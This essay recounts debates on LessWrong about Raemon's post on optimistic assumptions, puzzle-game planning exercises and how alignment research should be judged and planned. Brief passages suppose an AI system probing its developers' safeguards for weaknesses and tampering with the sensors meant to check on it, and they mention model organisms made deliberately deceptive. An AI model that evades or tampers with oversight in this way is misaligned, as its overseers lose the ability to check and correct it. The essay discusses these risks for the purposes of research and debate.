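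The comparison with security also assumes an opponent. One commenter contrasted building a prison, which people inside and outside will try to breach, with building a bridge, which only has to withstand nature. The commenter thought a puzzle designed to mislead people was a fair model of the prison, and expected first plans to succeed much more often in a bridge-building game, which would be easy to test. But a puzzle designer sets all the traps in advance, whereas a hostile AI system could look for weaknesses in whatever its developers built. A 30% failure rate measured in ordinary tests would therefore underestimate how often plans fail against such a system. People disagree about whether AI systems will be hostile in this way, so the analogy can't settle how likely alignment plans are to fail.

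### Whether to accept a problem with one attempt

Another commenter objected to the rules of the exercise, arguing that outside a game, a demand for a complete plan that works the first time is either perfectionism or a sign that the problem is probably impossible. The commenter said that almost all plans fail on the first try, even when competent people make them, and advised anyone who thinks they face such a problem to check that the constraint is real and, if it is, to work on something else.

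Someone replied with Yudkowsky's essay "Shut Up and Do the Impossible". People should take an easier route if they can find one, but there may not be one. The objector had claimed only that work stops being productive beyond some level of difficulty. Others answered that this level depends on the stakes and on judging the difficulty correctly, which the players had failed to do. When asked about surgery and bomb disposal, the objector said they allow fewer mistakes than most work, but a single mistake usually doesn't end everything.

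High stakes can justify working on a plan with a small chance of success, but they don't make success more likely. People who give up on a perfect first attempt can still try to reduce the danger, for example by delaying the system or finding tests that reveal more about it beforehand. The objector's advice is most useful if it leads people to look for such options rather than stop working on the problem while others go on to build the system.

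Some of the disagreement may come from confusing two standards for a plan, robustness and guaranteed success. One commenter quoted John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had argued that a new domain always contains surprises, so a strategy that fails at the first surprise is certain to fail. This argument requires only robustness. Critics who point out one case in which a plan fails may mean that a whole class of surprises would break it. The same commenter quoted Quintin Pope, who thought alignment researchers dismissed ideas too quickly because reasoning correctly without experiments is so hard. Pope's example was rewarding an AI for making people smile. He agreed that this was a terrible idea and would probably fail, but said that nobody had given a clear mechanistic reason why it had to.

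Experiments can settle some of these questions, but not those that arise only in systems smarter than humans. This is Yudkowsky's one-shot problem. One commenter thought alignment was only partly a one-shot problem, because some results from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones. Researchers might identify which results will carry over by analysing how the stronger systems will differ.

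Raemon started from the view that people get only one critical try and that most alignment research avoids the hard part. By the time of the discussion, he thought it just as urgent to break off parts of the problem that can be tested, because people can hardly ever solve a remote, complex problem on the first attempt. He was frustrated with pessimists who resisted this second point and with experimenters who in practice ignored the first. He wanted researchers to build test problems that resemble the final one as closely as possible, and to keep improving both their solutions and the tests. One existing example was work on "model organisms", in which researchers deliberately give a model a flaw such as deceptiveness to study it. He also wanted to train people to plan better where no such test exists.

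## How others used and disputed the post, 2024 to 2026

Raemon wrote that people are guessing about what counts as good research taste in alignment. On July 19, 2024, soon after his post appeared, Ruby published *How do we know that "good research" is good*. Ruby (2024) asked what people can mean when they call alignment research good and described two ways of judging it.

The better way is to evaluate research directly, by seeing whether it helped someone achieve a goal. If a treatment based on a finding about how cells signal to each other works, that shows the finding was useful. Until the trials finish, biologists can only predict that the treatment will work. Alignment research is still at the prediction stage, because nobody has aligned a superintelligent system. Like Raemon, Ruby doesn't think that results on current models settle whether the research will help with superintelligence,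 and counts their relevance to it as another prediction.

In the meantime, researchers rely on what Ruby calls eigen-evaluation, which works like PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. Everyone starts with an equal say. People whose work impresses others gain respect, so their opinions count for more, and the process repeats. Suppose Lena divides her vote equally between Omar and Tess, Omar divides his between Lena and Tess, and Tess gives hers to Lena. After one round, Lena has 50% of the influence, Tess 33% and Omar 17%. If they keep voting the same way, with each vote weighted by the voter's influence, the shares settle at 44%, 33% and 22%. Omar may have the only approach that would work, but the calculation can't show this because it uses only the researchers' opinions of one another.

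Ruby cited Raemon's post as a "cute illustration" of how badly people predict several steps beyond what they can test. An unknown inventor could prove that heavier-than-air flight was possible by building a machine that flew, but an unknown alignment theorist has to win over the people whose opinions already count. Ruby thought that relying on people's opinions in this way might be the best system available as long as they contribute their own judgements, but that it gets worse as they defer to whoever is already popular.

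A commenter on *How do we know that good research is good* objected that people can also reach agreement by argument. If everyone works out 67 × 23 in their head and some get it wrong, they can go through the steps together until all accept 1,541, without relying on anyone's reputation. Ruby accepted the example but doubted that the approach scales to alignment research. The commenter replied that it was the central example of what would work there. Alignment arguments are hard to check, so people rely on reputation instead, but the commenter saw this as a failure that researchers should resist.

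If Raemon is right about doubtful assumptions, the reputations of the people who hold them could make them harder to notice. When most people in a field need the same assumption, a newcomer who adopts it will find many respected people who agree. Their agreement looks like independent confirmation, even if each of them adopted the assumption because they needed it.

### Raemon's training and other people's attempts

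By September 2024 Raemon had spent a year practising on physics problems, difficult science questions, and puzzle and strategy games. In *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice*, he lists the skills that seemed most general, both in these exercises and in his day job. Some are mundane, such as taking naps and using paper or spreadsheets when a problem won't fit in one's head. He also lists asking what the goal is, backchaining, and having at least three plans or hypotheses. He finds that people with only two tend to treat all evidence as favouring one or the other.

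Recognizing which parts of your understanding are vague is a skill that bears directly on the puzzle sessions. In his early physics practice, Raemon would feel fairly sure of an answer, run out of ways to check it, and look it up, and he was wrong more often than right. Later he found a model of one problem so clear that any other answer would have surprised him. He still made mistakes, mostly through impatience, but he could tell which parts of his understanding were vague. He thinks Baba Is You players who lack this clarity convince themselves of shaky premises, while the true solution often feels clear and inevitable.

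If people can learn to notice that difference, the skill would help them more than a general warning about overconfidence, because they would know which guesses to distrust. But a solution may also feel inevitable because the player has just watched it work. To rule this out, players would have to record how clear each solution feels before they try it. Raemon recommends writing down such a note or a probability, but he gives no count of how often the answers that felt clear to him were right.

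It is harder to tell whether the training improved his real work. In the discussion of *The Think It Faster Exercise*, which is about reviewing one's own thinking to find quicker routes, Raemon said the practice had given him habits that let him have some thoughts faster and others he wouldn't have had otherwise. He admitted that asking whether it seems to save time isn't a conclusive test. When someone asked in autumn 2024 how he knew that puzzle skills transferred, he said he basically never felt stuck on impossible-looking problems any more, but called this weak evidence because people easily fool themselves. He also aimed to double the productivity of Lightcone, where he works, within 12 months. Because he planned to combine the training with automation by language models, success wouldn't have shown that the training worked.

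In early 2025 Raemon had not yet run the controlled trial sketched in his 2023 proposal, though he still hoped to. The trial would be expensive and would show only what works on average, while he thought most people care about whether the training helps in their own job. That is a fair reason to keep personal records too, but they can't replace the trial, because someone who plans better after a year of practice may have improved just from another year of experience.

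A research lead at Timaeus, an AI safety research group, played three levels of Baba Is You at Raemon's October 2024 workshop. The participant realized only afterwards that the same habit had caused trouble in all three levels, that of discarding possibilities too early when they conflicted with a confident view of how the game worked. This may be one reason the junior researchers saw only one way through.

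Local groups also used the material. In February 2025, the Cambridge Less Wrong Meetup in Massachusetts advertised a session called *Thinking Physics and Thinking Faster*. Raemon's post was required reading, and one goal was to make fewer optimistic assumptions. The organizers planned for participants to work on three physics problems, each alone, then in pairs, then as a group, and then to spend 15 minutes on Baba Is You. That was enough to introduce the idea but hardly enough for the full exercise.

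A group in Kitchener-Waterloo, Ontario, ran the exercise in spring 2025. One participant, kaleb, a mathematics PhD student, remembered the rules too well to be surprised but still found it worthwhile to write out a whole solution in advance. Many of the others found the exercise artificial because researchers always play around with a problem first. kaleb suggested telling players that early experiments are sometimes too expensive, or letting them run two or three small experiments before returning to their plans. Raemon replied that he had introduced the game as a counterbalance for people in fields that lean towards experiment. A participant who runs a policy nonprofit said the exercise gave definite steps to a planning process they had been following by feel.

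kaleb also suspected that the game was too similar to mathematical training, and wanted to try the same method on something foreign, such as making a wooden chair. That would be a better test of transfer than another level. If players predicted which steps of the carpentry would go wrong, they could compare their calibration there with their calibration in the game.

### Wentworth's explanation of the field

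In December 2024, the puzzle sessions appeared in a much harsher argument. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) claims that most AI safety researchers are "streetlighting", or working where progress is easy instead of where the important problem lies. The term comes from a joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth links to earlier arguments for the claim instead of trying to convince people who reject it, then asks how the field got that way.

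Wentworth's main answer is selection. In his example, Alice and Bob are new researchers. Alice spends months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge them. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything that matters, but Bob's output is easy to measure, unlike his effect on humanity's survival.

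This process can reshape a field even if everyone in it reasons well and believes nothing false. Suppose 50 newcomers work on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and after each round of funding, 20% of those on hard problems and 80% of those on easy ones continue. After two rounds, two people are left on the hard problems and 32 on the easy ones, so 94% of the field works on easy problems. Wentworth acknowledges that under this model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

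Wentworth adds a second explanation because he sees individual newcomers drift towards easy problems too. In his example, Carol, who is also studying latent knowledge, realizes that an AI could tamper with the sensors used to check on it. She briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start, and flinches away to something easier. She may justify the switch by saying that her work will help with near-term AI, or by adding a simplifying assumption and claiming that the problem would be impossible without it. Wentworth thinks it is most common not to consider whether the switch is justified at all. He writes that Raemon's workshop "apparently reproduced this phenomenon very reliably".

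The junior researchers in the sessions did say, as Wentworth has in mind, that their levels were impossible unless some guess was true. But "very reliably" is too strong, because the nine failed predictions came from only three people. Even if only 37% of such people reasoned this way, all three people in a sample would do so about one time in 20. A second group behaved similarly, but the later mixed group did better.

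The players also differ from Carol, who replaces a hard problem with an easier one and may never find out that it was the wrong one. They kept working on the same level and tested each guess within minutes. They may have felt the same discomfort when they got stuck, but the session records include probabilities and results, not whether anyone flinched first and found reasons later. None of this bears on selection, which Wentworth considers the larger part of the explanation.

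Wentworth and Raemon also want different remedies. Raemon is trying to train people, but Wentworth has tried that and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. Wentworth blames the problem on recruitment through student clubs of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do good as efficiently as possible. He would recruit people with roughly the ability of a physics postdoc, who in his experience can see ways to start on problems where others see none, and have them form a mostly separate community. Raemon's post had warned about brilliant physicists who oversimplify other fields. Both could be right, since the confidence that lets someone start on a hard problem can also make them slow to notice a bad assumption.

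Later reviewers on LessWrong disagreed about Wentworth's argument. One gave it −4 points, arguing that much of what he calls streetlighting is sensible attention to solvable problems, and that he got checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of researchers in the MATS programme. This reviewer thought most of the essay expressed a preference for physics-style work. Another gave it +4 and praised the account of flinching, but thought people can do great alignment work by following well-developed curiosity and taste without aiming directly at "the problem". An organizer of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had called an exception, was flattered but found blanket dismissals of other work silly. Someone replied that the other work has value, but that an additional researcher would do more good on neglected theory.

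### Vaintrob's objection and Raemon's reply

Dmitry Vaintrob, a former mathematician, accepted that planning a whole level in advance is hard but disliked the lesson people had drawn from it. In *Alignment is not all you need*, he wrote that people should avoid having to solve complex problems in one shot and give up on worlds where nobody learns anything new before the decisive step. Commenters had made a similar point in July 2024. Vaintrob added that the LessWrong community has a perfectionist streak and treats looking for an easier route as a lack of effort.

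Vaintrob was responding to an article by Adam Jones, who had looked for plans covering the whole of AI safety and found none clear and plausible. Vaintrob thought the search was a mistake. He compared researchers' knowledge to a map with many blanks, and argued that an end-to-end plan can only run through the parts already filled in, so it commits people to present ideas in a field that changes within months. He called this a streetlight effect. Wentworth and Vaintrob accuse nearly opposite groups of the same error. Vaintrob would rather develop several rough pictures of the future, consider how they fit with government and industry, and do good research that fills in the blanks. He still thinks some safety research is too abstract to be useful.

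Raemon replied on January 6, 2025. He said he had accepted these points by the time he finished the post, but had begun it with a different outlook, which left it somewhat disjointed. He agreed that real plans won't run from end to end, but thought planning was still essential and most people weren't doing it at all. He asked for a clear story of how someone's work fits into something that solves the hard parts.

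He plans backwards from the key problems and forwards through manageable goals that give at least tolerable feedback. He works in cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as OODA loops. He plans the current cycle fully, and sometimes the next. Beyond that, he makes the plan as concrete as he can, assuming the first cycle changes nothing important, and pictures how the results would benefit the world. He expects to revise all of it.

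The distant parts of such a plan will probably change. If each cycle has a 50% chance of forcing a change to everything after it, the plan for the fifth cycle has a 0.5⁴, or about 6%, chance of reaching that cycle unchanged. This supports Vaintrob's view if plans are meant to tell people what to do later. But Raemon mainly uses the distant steps to check whether today's work could lead anywhere useful, and a plan can pass or fail that check even if nobody carries it out.

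Vaintrob answered that he and Raemon largely agreed and that, as he remembered it, he had objected more to other responses, which told researchers to get better at solving such puzzles in one shot. They still differed over which skill matters. In the chess clubs of Vaintrob's school days, players had to plan in their heads because they had to move any piece they touched, but strong players in friendly games move the pieces around freely to show each other ideas. He thinks that tracking many moves in advance is largely a beginner's skill, and that science advances through better intuitions. If so, the exercise may be most useful to people new to a field, the group Raemon first had in mind.

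### One company's assumptions

In March 2025 Raemon applied his suspicion to Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. As he understood its strategy, Anthropic wanted to stay at the frontier, build AI of roughly human ability, and use it to help align stronger systems, correcting mistakes along the way. He thought this approach would break down when systems became vastly superhuman. Getting through that stage, he believed, would require what he called technical philosophy, the ability to define abstract concepts precisely enough that the definitions hold up even when a very powerful system optimizes for them.

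Raemon estimated at least a 60% chance that aligning superintelligence would be really hard. He thought even a 15% chance of needing a pause of 10 to 30 years would make it a mistake to race as Anthropic did. An Anthropic employee agreed that 15% would matter but put the chance at about 5%. Raemon was pleased to have found such a clear crux. He then guessed that employees had biased reasons for thinking the chance was so low, and cited *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*.

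The post only weakly supports that guess. The puzzle players called an assumption doubtful before giving it 70%, but Raemon doesn't show that the employee ever lowered a higher estimate. People who consider alignment manageable are also more likely to join an AI company, so employees could have low estimates without their judgement having worsened. Distinguishing these explanations would require asking people for their estimates before they join and again a few years later. Raemon acknowledged that his own hopes also depended on moderately strong AI helping with the problem, so the same suspicion applies to him. He added that after years of arguing with Anthropic's employees, he had found it harder to make a decisive case than he expected.

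The supposed crux wasn't a crux for everyone. One commenter, who also gave about 5%, said that even 50% wouldn't change their strategy much. They guessed, with very low confidence, that a well-used one-year pause would cut the risk from around 40% to 20%, and thought it would be much easier to achieve than a 20-year pause. Another commenter questioned the link between philosophy and difficulty, arguing that a philosophical question can be unanswerable even when the thing it refers to is easy to work with.

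In January 2026, a comment in the discussion of LessWrong users' review of 2024 posts linked to Raemon's post. One reader wrote under the post that it was the most concrete of his series on feedback loops, and that they now check more often whether hope is distorting their thinking. Someone who nominated *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice*, partly to represent all his posts, credited Raemon with sustaining the effort to improve human reasoning while attention moved to AI. The nominator found it hard to make time for such training and had the impression that Raemon had stopped too.
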